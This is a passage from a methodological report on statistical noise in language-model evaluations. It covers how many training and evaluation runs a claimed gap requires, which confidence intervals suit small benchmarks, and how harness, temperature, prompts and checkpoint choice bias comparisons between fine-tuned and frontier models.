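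Answer noise can be large for software agents, which take many steps to finish a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds (the programs that let a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to a within-question variance of 0.11, close to the value in the example above.

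The ranges look more alarming than the standard deviations partly because a range tends to grow with the number of runs, from an expected 1.7σ for three runs to 3.1σ for ten. Still, with σ at 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, so a leaderboard lead of that size is weak evidence when it is based on one run of each agent.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) didn't give a smaller deviation than the recommended setting in any of the six pairs of configurations. Pooled over the six, the deviation was 1.49 points at temperature 0 and 1.24 at the recommended setting, a difference that could be chance. Rounding differences are enough to start two runs on different paths, and an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one pair of runs, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched for a class while the other checked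 the source code, and only the second run fixed the bug.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can increase the variance between questions even when it makes answers repeatable. For example, if a model's success rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at temperature 1, the question variance is 1/12 and the average within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its favoured answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the answer noise but triples the question variance to 1/4, which extra answers cannot reduce. Wang observed a similar shift on the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, where question noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, with about the same total.

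Temperature can also change the average score. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-Preview with one scaffold solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. A low-temperature test of that model would not measure its normal performance.

For tests that need no written reasoning, Miller suggests using the probability that the model gives to the correct option as the score, instead of sampling an answer. This removes answer noise completely. The method doesn't work for most models trained with reinforcement learning, because they reason before they answer.

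**Related questions** add less precision than the same number of unrelated ones. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and DROP has many questions about each of its text passages. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on both benchmarks, with and without accounting for these groups. The correct standard error, which accounts for them, was 1.9 times the naive one on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give about the same precision as 1,030 unrelated ones, and 1,030 is the right N for planning.

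### Measuring the terms separately

A laboratory that has saved every graded answer can estimate answer noise well without repeating the training. If a model solves a question c times out of K, the estimated variance within that question is (c/K)(1 − c/K) × K/(K − 1). For six successes in eight attempts, this gives 0.75 × 0.25 × 8/7 = 0.21. The average of these variances over all questions estimates A, and √(A/(N × K)) is the answer noise in one run's score.

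Estimating the variance question by question is far more precise than estimating it from the averages of whole evaluation runs. Wang compares the two methods using five answers to each of 100 questions, where every answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The estimate from the five run averages was about 500 times as variable as the question-by-question estimate. The advantage is smaller, but still large, when questions are easy or hard.

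The question-by-question method doesn't work for training noise, because retraining can change the scores on many questions together. The usual approach is to subtract the answer variance from the run-to-run variance, but with three runs the result is often negative. In the example above, the true run-to-run variance is 3.0 squared points with one answer per question, and answer noise accounts for 2.0 of that. By the three-run formula for s given earlier, the observed variance falls below 2.0 in 49% of experiments, which makes the estimated training variance negative. With eight answers per question, this happens 18% of the time. A result of zero or less means three runs were too few to measure training noise, and a planner shouldn't enter that noise as zero.

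### Intervals on small benchmarks

Benchmarks for the strongest models are often short, because hard questions are expensive to write and check. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean, is too narrow for these benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with a known true accuracy and counted how often each type of interval contained it. The usual interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

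Suppose that a model solves 27 of the 30 problems on AIME. The usual standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/30) = 5.5 points, so the interval runs from 79% to 101%. If the model solves all 30, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy p and z = 1.96 is

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

This gives 74% to 97% for 27 correct answers and 89% to 100% for 30. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. It is the middle 95% of a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of correct answers plus 1 and the number of wrong answers plus 1.

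Miller's recommendations rely on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues reject for smaller benchmarks but accept for those with thousands of questions. The difference is modest on all but the shortest tests. At 100 questions, the interval it gives is about 10% too narrow. Leaving out training noise can cause a much larger error. Both intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend also assume one fixed model that answers each question once. When a model answers each question several times, those answers form a group, and counting them as separate questions would make the interval too narrow.

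### How many runs a gap requires

Before planning, the team has to choose the smallest gap that would matter, such as the gain that would justify switching recipes. A promising gap from an earlier small experiment is a poor basis for this choice because it is probably an overestimate.

If σ is known, the number of runs needed for each recipe is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / gap)² = 15.7 × (σ / gap)²

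The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a gap of 2 points and Bjarnason and colleagues' median σ of 1.5, the formula gives 8.8, which rounds up to the 9 runs in their planning table. A gap of 1 point takes 36 runs, because halving the gap quadruples the number. With their largest σ, 1.8, a gap of 2 points takes 13 runs.

As in the three-run case, this formula is too optimistic for small experiments. The next table shows the number of runs per recipe for 80% power with each method:

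| True gap | Formula with known σ | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 2 | 4 |
| 2σ | 4 | 6 |
| 1.33σ (2 points at σ = 1.5) | 9 | 10 |
| 1σ | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5σ | 63 | 64 |

Adding one run to the formula's answer corrects it in most cases, and adding two is enough for the largest gaps. The error matters most when teams are tempted to use very few runs. For a gap of 2σ, four runs per recipe give a power of about 65%. In Bjarnason and colleagues' table, several entries for gaps of 5 and 10 points require only one run per agent. A single score has no spread, so one run per agent can support a claim of such a gap only if σ comes from earlier experiments.

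Their σ measures only answer noise in fixed agents, so anyone comparing training recipes must also include training noise. If training noise is 1.0 point, combining it in quadrature with their 1.5 points gives a σ of 1.8 points, and the t-test then needs 14 runs per recipe to detect a gap of 2 points.

The number of runs needed depends on σ squared, so reducing σ can greatly reduce the amount of training. In the example with training noise of 1.0 point and 500 questions, detecting a gap of 2 points takes 13 runs per recipe if each model answers each question once. With eight answers per question, six runs per recipe give almost exactly 80% power. That plan supports conclusions only about the 500 questions in the benchmark.

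Verma's (2026) book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, assumes a much larger σ of 5 points between training runs. The formula then gives 16 runs per recipe for a gap of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. Verma concludes that most reported small gains could not meet this standard. That conclusion depends heavily on σ, which was below 5 points in all the repeated-training studies described earlier and below 1 in some of them. If σ is 1 point, a 2-point gain takes 6 runs per recipe instead of about 99.

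In one caption in Verma's chapter, a 5-point gain at three runs is described as "already defensible". With a σ of 5 points, however, three runs would detect a true gain of that size only about 16% of the time. The same case is listed as only suggestive in the accompanying table.

Verma also reports cutting the required number of runs from 56 to about 7 by storing weights at 4-bit precision, which lowered σ to about a third of its previous value. If that result holds up, the method would increase statistical power without adding runs. But a threefold difference between two standard deviations is significant only with at least six runs per recipe, and a recipe that reduces variation between runs isn't useful if it also trains a worse model.

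### Finding σ before the experiment

The standard way to estimate σ is a pilot, a small set of runs made before the main experiment. Colas and colleagues show how a short pilot can mislead, using a true gap of 0.9σ, which needs 17 runs per algorithm to detect with 80% power in a one-sided test. A five-run pilot can easily underestimate σ by 40%. The calculation then gives 7 runs, for which the true power is a little under 50%.

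Three-run pilots are worse. The planned number of runs is proportional to s², and the same formula for s implies that 39% of three-run pilots lead to a plan with less than half the runs needed. Colas and colleagues therefore advise using a 20-run pilot and adding more runs to the main experiment than the calculation gives. For a language model, though, a 20-run pilot could cost more than the main experiment.

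A cheaper source is the set of runs that a team already has from trying out variants, pooled if they plausibly share a σ. The team can then plan with a pessimistic value, chosen so that the true σ lies below it in 80% of pilots:

| Pilot data | Multiply the pooled deviation by | Effect on the planned number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe, 3 runs | 2.1 | × 4.5 |
| Two recipes, 3 runs each | 1.6 | × 2.4 |
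| Six recipes, 3 runs each | 1.24 | × 1.5 |
| One recipe, 20 runs | 1.18 | × 1.4 |

Eighteen runs spread over six recipes are almost as informative about σ as twenty runs of one recipe, and they also serve another purpose. If a team has only three runs of one recipe, the pessimistic value is so high that a published σ may be a better guide, provided it comes from a similar model, benchmark and training method. A team can also calculate the plan for a low, a middle and a high σ, as Bjarnason and colleagues do in their table. The team then knows before training starts whether the high value would make the experiment unaffordable.

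### When the runs are too expensive

Many groups can't afford the number of runs that a power calculation gives. Colas and colleagues favour choosing the power in advance, doing the required runs and then applying a test. *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, a set of lecture slides from UPMC in Paris, reduces this to a rule that 15 seeds are generally enough. Fifteen runs per recipe give 80% power to detect a gap of about 1.06σ, and smaller gaps need more runs.

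In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examine what conclusions 3 to 10 runs can support. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games, and repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from the results. The uncertainty in the usual summary, the median score across games, became small only with 50 to 100 runs. When they artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 10%, they needed about 100 runs to detect the improvement in the median.

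Because few projects can pay for that, they recommend combining the runs from all tasks into one score with a confidence interval. They prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of all results and averages the rest. They compute the interval with a bootstrap that resamples the runs separately within each task. They avoid significance tests because these reduce the evidence to a yes or no, and readers tend to take "not significant" as proof of no effect.

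Pooling over tasks reduces the small-sample problem but doesn't eliminate it. With three runs per game, resampling still gives a standard error that is only √(2/3), or about 82%, of the correct value, however many games there are. For an average over many games, a nominal 95% interval then covers the true value about 89% of the time, compared with about 94% for ten runs. In the paper's simulations, too, the intervals were too narrow at three runs and good from about ten.

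The method has a larger problem with language models. On Atari, each algorithm trains separately on every game, so 26 games with three runs each involve 78 training runs. Researchers usually train a language model once and then test it on every benchmark, so three runs tested on 26 benchmarks are still only three training runs, and a lucky run may score well on all 26. Resampling each benchmark separately would treat these shared errors as independent and make the interval too narrow. The correct procedure is to resample whole training runs, but three runs again give only ten distinct averages.

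The two positions are closer than they seem, since a 95% interval for a gap excludes zero exactly when the matching test is significant at 5%. Intervals are the better way to report a result, because they show how large the gap might be. A team still needs to plan the number of runs, and it can plan for interval width as easily as for power. With three runs per recipe, the 95% interval for the gap is ± 2.27 pooled standard deviations. Six runs per recipe narrow it to ± 1.29, and nine to ± 1.0. If the team can afford only three runs per recipe and expects a gap of 1σ, the experiment is unlikely to distinguish that gap from zero under either approach.

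**Sequential testing** saves runs when the gap is large. The team starts with a few runs, tests the gap, and adds more runs only if the result is unclear. An ordinary test is unsuitable for this because each repeated test adds another chance of a false positive. Testing five times at equally spaced points, each at the 5% level, raises the overall false positive rate to about 14%.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) describes a permutation test that accounts for testing repeatedly as runs are added. In its example, each algorithm starts with five runs and gets five more after every undecided test, up to 30. For a simulated running robot, five runs each were enough to separate SAC and PPO. For a hopping robot, the test needed ten runs to show that SAC was better than two other algorithms, and 30 runs did not separate SAC from PPO. The paper describes SAC and PPO as performing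 equally on the hopping robot, but the experiment only failed to find a difference.

Like any permutation test, AdaStop can't reach a decision after three runs each. Five runs against five can give a p-value as low as 2/252, or 0.008, which would just be low enough if a team divided the 5% significance level equally over six looks. The method therefore needs at least ten training runs in total to compare two recipes. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that many repeats are impossible when a single run takes weeks, and give language-model training as an example.

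A team willing to assume a bell curve can use a smaller version. The team tests after three runs per recipe and, if the result isn't significant, again after six. Each test is at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%. To be significant, the gap between the means must exceed 2.85 pooled standard deviations at three runs or 1.52 at six. With a single test at the 5% level, the threshold would be 2.27 at three runs or 1.29 at six. If the true gap is 4σ, the experiment ends after three runs per recipe more than 80% of the time.

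### One large run and several small ones

When even three runs of the full-size model cost too much, a team can train a smaller model several times with each recipe and the large model only once with each. The team can estimate both the gain and σ from the small runs. If σ is the same at both sizes, the team can also use it to judge the gap between the two large models. With a σ pooled over 12 degrees of freedom, two single runs have to differ by at least 2.18 × √2 = 3.1 pooled deviations to be significant at the 5% level, which is 4.2 points for Li's pooled deviation of 1.35 points.

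This design assumes that σ carries over from the small model to the large one, but published evidence conflicts on how σ changes with size. Li's comparisons of SimPO with DPO at two sizes suggest that the gain may not carry over either. The repeated runs therefore support a claim about the recipe only at the small size. One pair of large models can reveal a serious failure but gives only a rough estimate of the gain at that size.

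A team can also spread single runs over different settings, for example by training both recipes once on each of six base models and counting how often the new recipe wins. If the recipes are equally good, the chance that one of them wins all six is 2 × (½)⁶, or 3%. With five base models it is 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Six wins out of six give little information about the size of the gain on any one model, but they are better evidence than six repeats on a single model that the recipe will help on a seventh.

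## Comparing a fine-tuned model with a frontier model

A laboratory can retrain its own model but not a provider's frontier model, so three API runs test the same trained model three times. When a comparison gives a mean and standard deviation over three runs for both models, the fine-tuned model's deviation can include training noise, but the frontier model's includes only answer noise and the effect of any changes the provider made to the service between runs.

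### What each side's runs can support

The difference between the two sides limits what a paper can claim:

| Fine-tuned side | Frontier side | Claim the design can support |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, tested three times | Three API runs | This checkpoint scores higher than this version of the frontier model |
| Three training runs | Three API runs | Models trained with this recipe score higher on average than this version |
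| Three training runs | One API run | The same claim about the recipe, if the answer noise of the API run can be estimated another way |

No number of API runs can show that a laboratory's training method is better than the provider's. For its own agents, *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports a check across training seeds separately from the results of its main checkpoint. The check used three training seeds and tested each resulting checkpoint with three evaluation seeds.

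Many papers report a standard deviation for the trained models but only a single score for the frontier model. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) fine-tuned eight small open models to assign emergency patients a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They used supervised training, but reinforcement learning papers make the same kind of comparison. Their best model, with 4 billion parameters, matched the recorded level in 65.98 ± 1.65% of test cases over five seeds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it in 62.68% of cases, with no standard deviation given.

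Claude's score comes from a single pass over about 418 cases. With a within-question variance of 0.10, as in the earlier planning example, the score has answer noise of about 1.5 points. Without this noise, the 95% interval for the lead would be 3.3 ± 2.0 points. Including it raises the standard error of the lead from 0.7 to 1.7 points, and the lead falls just short of significance. Two more passes through the API would have reduced the noise and cost very little compared with the training.

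In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) claim to beat frontier models by using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for a second model, gpt-oss-20b. On the puzzle benchmark Enigmata, gpt-oss-20b solved 51.6% of questions with the trained model's prompts, 44.8% with prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the scores were 27.5%, 23.0% and 22.2%, in the same order.

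The error bars in *RLPE* are standard errors over ten prompts per model, each written after the model was given a different batch of examples. All ten of the trained model's prompts on a benchmark came from one training run, so the error bars support a claim about that checkpoint. A second training run might produce a much larger or smaller lead. The paper also provides some evidence for the training method, because Singhal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three benchmarks, and all three wrote better prompts than the untrained model, by 8 to 24 points.

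### Settings that shift the score but not the deviation

A setting that stays the same in every run adds nothing to the standard deviation, however much it shifts the mean.

The ten-run tests by Bjarnason and colleagues show how much the harness can matter. DeepSWE-Preview has 32 billion parameters, and its developers trained it with reinforcement learning inside the R2E-Gym harness. Devstral-2 is Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, which the team accessed through the company's API. The other harness, nano-agent, was the team's own, so neither model had trained in it.

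| Model | R2E-Gym | nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 34.4 ± 1.5% | 31.4 ± 1.0% |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9 ± 1.5% | 63.5 ± 1.1% |

A paper that used only R2E-Gym would have reported that DeepSWE-Preview matches Devstral-2, a model almost four times its size. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-Preview trails by 32 points. The standard deviations are small for both models in both harnesses, so they don't indicate that the comparison depends on the harness. DeepSWE-Preview lost only 3 points outside its training harness, so its R2E-Gym score was not badly inflated. The models tied in R2E-Gym because Devstral-2 did so poorly there.

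The harness can also change the ranking of frontier models. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 engineering tasks, ran most of its models in seven harnesses, three times each. Claude Opus 5 beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon 41.9% to 31.1% in the OpenHands harness, but Gemini led 43.2% to 40.8% in Claude Code. *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark of molecular simulations, found that Claude Opus 4.8's whole advantage over GPT-5.5 came from OpenHands. There was no detectable difference in two other harnesses, so the paper doesn't rank the two models.

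Reinforcement learning may also teach skills that are specific to one harness. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on software tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The trained model gained 6.3 points over the untrained model in one of its training harnesses (95% interval 2.4 to 10.6) and 1.6 points in a harness it had not trained in (interval −2.2 to 5.4). The intervals overlap enough that the two gains could be equal, but the second result alone wouldn't support a claim of improvement.

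If the training harness is the only one available, the team should say so in the paper. Otherwise, the team can test both models in a harness that neither was trained in, or test each in the harness that suits it best. The second option is closer to how customers use the models, but the team has to choose each harness on separate tasks, because picking the best of seven harnesses by test score would inflate the result.

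Mehta and Chen also trained a model to read values off charts using a Python interpreter and a cropping tool. With both tools, training raised accuracy on the Chartography benchmark from 39.4% to 50.6%. Without them, the model scored 15.9% before training and 16.1% after. The tools alone raised the untrained model's score by 23.5 points, about twice the 11.2 points that training added with tools. If only one of the models being compared has tools, the difference in scores therefore mostly reflects the tools.

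**Reasoning and token budget.** Providers let customers choose how much a frontier model reasons before answering. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business data tasks, raising the effort setting from low to medium added 17.0 points to Claude Opus 5.5's score. Going up to high added 5.9 more, and extra-high another 4.0. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 changed by less than 2 points beyond medium. Setting every model to medium effort therefore lowers some models' scores far more than others'.

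A model's score can fall when it uses more effort. *The Endless Exam* (2026) scores mathematical constructions, with higher scores being better. On 45 problems at medium effort, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.6. At high effort, Astra's score rose to 91.5 and Fable's fell to 36.9. The share of Fable's answers that were valid also fell, from 87% to 44%, which suggests a problem with limits or formatting more than weaker mathematics. Anyone who finds such a drop should read the invalid answers before publishing the score.

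A fine-tuned model may do best at the effort level used in training. On Mehta and Chen's held-out software tasks, training added 8.6 points at medium effort, the training level, but only 2.4 at full effort, with an interval that included zero. Moving from medium to full effort slightly lowered the trained model's score but raised the untrained model's. A laboratory that tests both models at its training setting may therefore compare its own model at its best with a frontier model well below its best.

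Token limits can have a similar effect. A cap that suits a fine-tuned model's short answers may cut off a frontier model in the middle of its reasoning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports, next to each accuracy, the share of answers cut off at its 4,352-token cap. If readers have this share for both models, they can see whether the cap affected the result.

In nano-agent, DeepSWE-Preview's score dropped from 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 to 20.4% at temperature 0. In R2E-Gym, it dropped from 34.4% to 19.2%. Devstral-2's score changed by at most half a point in either harness. Using the temperature each developer recommends is fairer than running both models at 0, which would lower DeepSWE-Preview's score by 11 to 15 points and barely change Devstral-2's.

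Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested how prompt and answer format affect the scores of the DeepSeek R1-Distill models. They used 64 answers per question, which made the scores repeatable to within 1.4 points. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed scores by less than 2 points. Switching between published versions of the same AIME problems, which handle diagrams differently, changed them by up to 3.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer changed scores by more than 5 points in most cases. Some evaluation code always puts the correct answer first.

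Replacing the whole prompt can have a much larger effect. The *RLPE* experiments tested gpt-oss-20b on PlanBench, which involves planning how to stack blocks. Without any change to its weights, the model solved about 5% of problems with the official prompt and 58% with prompts from Claude Opus 5. Most tests will show smaller effects, because Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b improves a lot when it reasons more.

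A frontier model may decline a question, and an API may time out. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trained a small model to forecast events, Gemini Pro submitted a forecast for 94% of questions, while all the other models in the main comparison submitted 99–100%. Reinforcement learning had raised the small model's rate from 79% to about 100%, so part of what the model learned was to submit an answer consistently.

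Suppose 2% of requests time out on a 500-question test and the scoring code marks them wrong. A model that would have solved seven of those ten questions loses 1.4 points, which is most of the 1.7-point lead in this report's running example. A sensible rule is to retry technical failures up to a fixed limit, count refusals as wrong because they leave the user without an answer, and report how many of each occurred. The team should set the rule before seeing any scores.

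### Weak baselines, leaked questions and chosen checkpoints

Researchers tune their own model for months and may run the model they compare it with only once, with default settings. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven popular reinforcement learning papers gave for untrained models against official or standardised results. Most of the papers reported baselines that were far too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below a correctly tested untrained one. The baselines were probably low because of the settings described above, including answer formats that the scoring code couldn't read, unsuitable temperatures and short token limits.

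One of the seven papers reported that training with random rewards raised a model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, against 28.8 points with correct rewards. If the baseline score is too low, both gains are too high by the same amount, so the 7.4-point advantage of correct rewards is unaffected. When a fine-tuned model is compared with a frontier model, however, any error in the frontier model's score changes the gap between them by the same amount. One check is to run the frontier model in the same harness on a benchmark for which its maker or an independent tester has published a score. If the result is several points below the published score, the harness needs fixing before the two models are compared.

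**Contamination** means a model has already seen the test questions, or something close to them, during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of it in the Qwen2.5 models on MATH500 and other widely used mathematics benchmarks. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, but training with random or incorrect rewards did not. Surprising gains from random rewards had appeared mostly with Qwen2.5 on the older benchmarks.

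Contamination could favour either the fine-tuned model or the frontier model, and the customer can't inspect the provider's training data. More runs don't help, because a memorised answer is likely to be correct every time. The best protection is to use questions written after both models finished training. A laboratory can at least remove overlapping material from its own training data, as Mehta and Chen did when they removed every training task drawn from a repository that also appeared in their main coding benchmarks.

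A related problem arises when the judge comparing two models also provided the training reward for one of them. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) used a judge model's scores as the training reward, and the same judge then gave the trained model 9.514 and Claude Opus 4.6 9.365. The intervals are about 0.02 wide and far apart, but they don't account for the trained model having learned to produce what this judge scores highly. The paper acknowledges this and adds a second evaluation based on estimated effects on users, in which its model also came first. Mehta and Chen trained with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge but used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade some of their tests, namely three instruction-following benchmarks.

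**Choosing the best checkpoint or seed on the test set** inflates only the fine-tuned model's score, because the frontier model has only one checkpoint. The best of three runs that differ only by chance scores on average 0.85σ above the mean. With a σ of 0.7 points, that adds 0.6 points to the lead. If answer noise and training noise contribute equally to σ, half of that gain is real, because the chosen checkpoint is slightly better than the others, and the other half would disappear in a new test.

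*Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) tested each model on its benchmarks every 25 steps of a 500-step run and reports the checkpoint with the best average. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be 1.87σ too high on average. The true inflation is probably lower, since neighbouring checkpoints are similar and later ones are often better. Much of this inflation cancels when a paper compares two training methods, as this one does, and picks the best of 20 checkpoints for each, but none of it cancels when a fine-tuned model is compared with a fixed frontier model.

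The model that beat Claude in the emergency-department study was the best of 24 combinations of starting model and training method. Eleven of the 24 averaged above Claude's score, which makes the result more believable, but the best model's 3.3-point lead is probably too high because the model was chosen for having the highest score.

Choosing a checkpoint on separate questions and using the test set only once keeps the choice from biasing the score. *ParetoRSI-Gym* used a proxy test for this purpose. For the models trained by Claude Code, the chosen checkpoints scored on average 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than the final ones across all five benchmarks, but gains of that size are uncertain with only three seeds.

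### Whether the frontier model should get examples

A fine-tuned model has seen hundreds or thousands of examples of the task. The frontier model often gets a one-paragraph instruction.

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned small models to identify relationships between people, places and organisations in text. On a scale from 0 to 1, their half-billion-parameter model averaged 0.83 on general text, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both frontier models received a minimal prompt without examples. RoBERTa, a much older type of language model, also beat both frontier models after training on the task. Christou and Tsoumakas conclude that the advantage comes from adapting to the task, and that their comparison doesn't show that small models are intrinsically stronger.

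The best argument for giving the frontier model examples is that a real customer would do so. Anyone with enough labelled data to fine-tune a model can easily paste twenty examples into a prompt. Without them, the frontier model has to guess the labelling conventions. In the emergency-department study, the trained models learned from about 1,250 labelled cases, in which level 4 was very rare and level 5 never occurred. Claude's prompt described all five levels but gave no examples. On a second measure that also accepts most answers one level too urgent, Claude scored highest, at 82.5% against 80.6% for the best trained model. Part of the trained model's lead on exact matches may therefore come from learning where these nurses set the boundaries between levels. Chandak and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the same model given a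 few examples in its prompt instead.

There are also good reasons to give the frontier model no help. Many people use frontier models without examples, and researchers may want to measure what those people get. A fixed, simple prompt is easy to repeat and leaves little room for manipulation. Prompt tuning has no natural end point, so a critic can always say that another week of work would have raised the frontier model's score. A prompt tuned on the test questions would bias the result in the frontier model's favor.

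Whether a fine-tuned model beats a frontier model can depend on how the frontier model is used. On PlanBench, gpt-oss-20b solved 46.6% of problems with prompts from the model trained by Singhal and colleagues, and 43.5% with prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol working alone. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside GEPA and TextGrad, two automatic prompt optimisers that test many candidate prompts on validation questions and keep the best. Those prompts scored 50.8% and 51.5%, higher than the trained model's. On the other two benchmarks, the trained model beat GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without an optimiser.

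A plain prompt is enough if a paper claims only that its fine-tuned model beats a frontier model "without examples" and keeps those words in the headline. If the paper recommends fine-tuning over an API, the frontier model should get examples from the fine-tuned model's training set and a prompt tuned on the same validation set. Reporting both scores takes one more set of API runs and shows how much of the lead depends on the prompt.

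### How quickly "frontier" dates

*Do Your Own Research*, published in October 2026, has a results section headed "Beating the frontier". It reports a forecasting error of 0.254 for its trained model and 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. In the same month, *PLE* reported scores for two later models in that series, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The trained model cost about 5% as much per question as Claude Opus 4.5, which is a more robust result than a lead of 0.002 over an older model.

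New versions of frontier models often improve on the previous version by more than the leads that papers report for fine-tuned models. In the Claude Code harness, Opus 5.5 scored 9.8 points above Opus 5 on *PLE*. On *Argo-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-6 Sol by 12.8 points, with an interval from 6.8 to 19.1. A claim to beat "GPT" or "Claude" therefore means little without the full version name, the effort setting and the test dates.

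Providers can also change a model without changing its name. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs in FORM, a language for algebra. Its stated reasons for excluding API models are cost and that providers often update weights without offering a fixed version. Excluding them makes the results repeatable, but the results can't show how the model compares with the best available ones. Testing a dated version is a better solution when the provider offers one. Otherwise, the team can spread the API runs over several days and repeat a small set of questions at the end, since three runs in one afternoon would not reveal a change made the following week.

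A new model may also come out during a study. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, which was released during the research, and reported its score below the main ranking as a later addition. This gives readers the newer result without changing the planned comparison.

### A lead of 1.7 points, worked through

Suppose a laboratory trains a model three times with the same recipe and gets a score of 71.8 ± 0.7 (mean ± sample standard deviation). A frontier model gets 70.1 ± 0.4 over three API runs. Both models answer the same 500 questions, and each run's score is averaged over eight answers per question.

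Welch's test is appropriate because the two models' scores have different kinds of noise. Its 95% interval for the lead, calculated earlier, is 0.3 to 3.1 points.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the three training runs. If the laboratory used hundreds of API runs to learn the frontier model's average exactly, the interval would be 1.7 ± 4.30 × 0.7/√3, or about 0.0 to 3.4 points. This is wider than before, despite the extra data, because three training runs alone leave only 2 degrees of freedom, while Welch's formula gave 3.18. The lead is therefore borderline significant, and more training runs would help more than further API runs.

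The next calculation estimates how the two sides would compare on new questions of the same kind. For each of the 500 questions, the laboratory averages all the answers on each side and subtracts one average from the other. The mean difference is again 1.7 points. The standard deviation of the differences is assumed to be 0.35, where a difference of 1 means that one side always solves a question and the other never does. With the question and answer variances of the planning example, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two sides' success rates. The standard error is then 0.35/√500, or 1.57 points, which gives an interval of 1.7 ± 3.1 points, from about −1.4 to 4.8.

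That interval treats the three trained models as fixed. Adding the variance of their mean, 0.7²/3, raises the standard error only to 1.62 points, so the interval that accounts for both training noise and question noise is −1.5 to 4.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, unless the standard deviation of 0.7 greatly understates the true training noise.

| 95% interval for the lead | What it covers | Sentence it permits |
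|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 3.1 | New training runs and API runs, same questions | "On these 500 questions, models trained with our recipe score higher on average than version X, tested on these dates with these settings." |
| −1.4 to 4.8 | New questions, same three trained models | "On new questions of this kind, our three models could average anywhere from 1.4 points below version X to 4.8 points above it." |
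| −1.5 to 4.9 | New questions and new training runs | "We can't yet say whether our recipe beats version X on questions of this kind." |

None of these intervals supports the claim "our model outperforms frontier models". The laboratory could make a more modest claim if it had decided in advance that a deficit of up to 1 point was acceptable, for example because its model is far cheaper to run. It could then use the one-sided test described earlier. The lower end of the 90% interval, with training noise included, is −0.97 points, just within that limit, so the laboratory could say that its recipe is at most 1 point worse than version X on questions of this kind.

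To show an actual lead on new questions, the laboratory needs a longer test. If the lead stayed at 1.7 points and the differences kept their standard deviation of 0.35, the interval for the same three models would exclude zero with about 1,630 questions. The test would need about 3,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

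## Reporting a three-run result and judging someone else's

One paragraph of a paper can hold most of the information a reader needs to judge a gap such as 71.8 ± 0.7 against 70.1 ± 0.4.

### The minimum report

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
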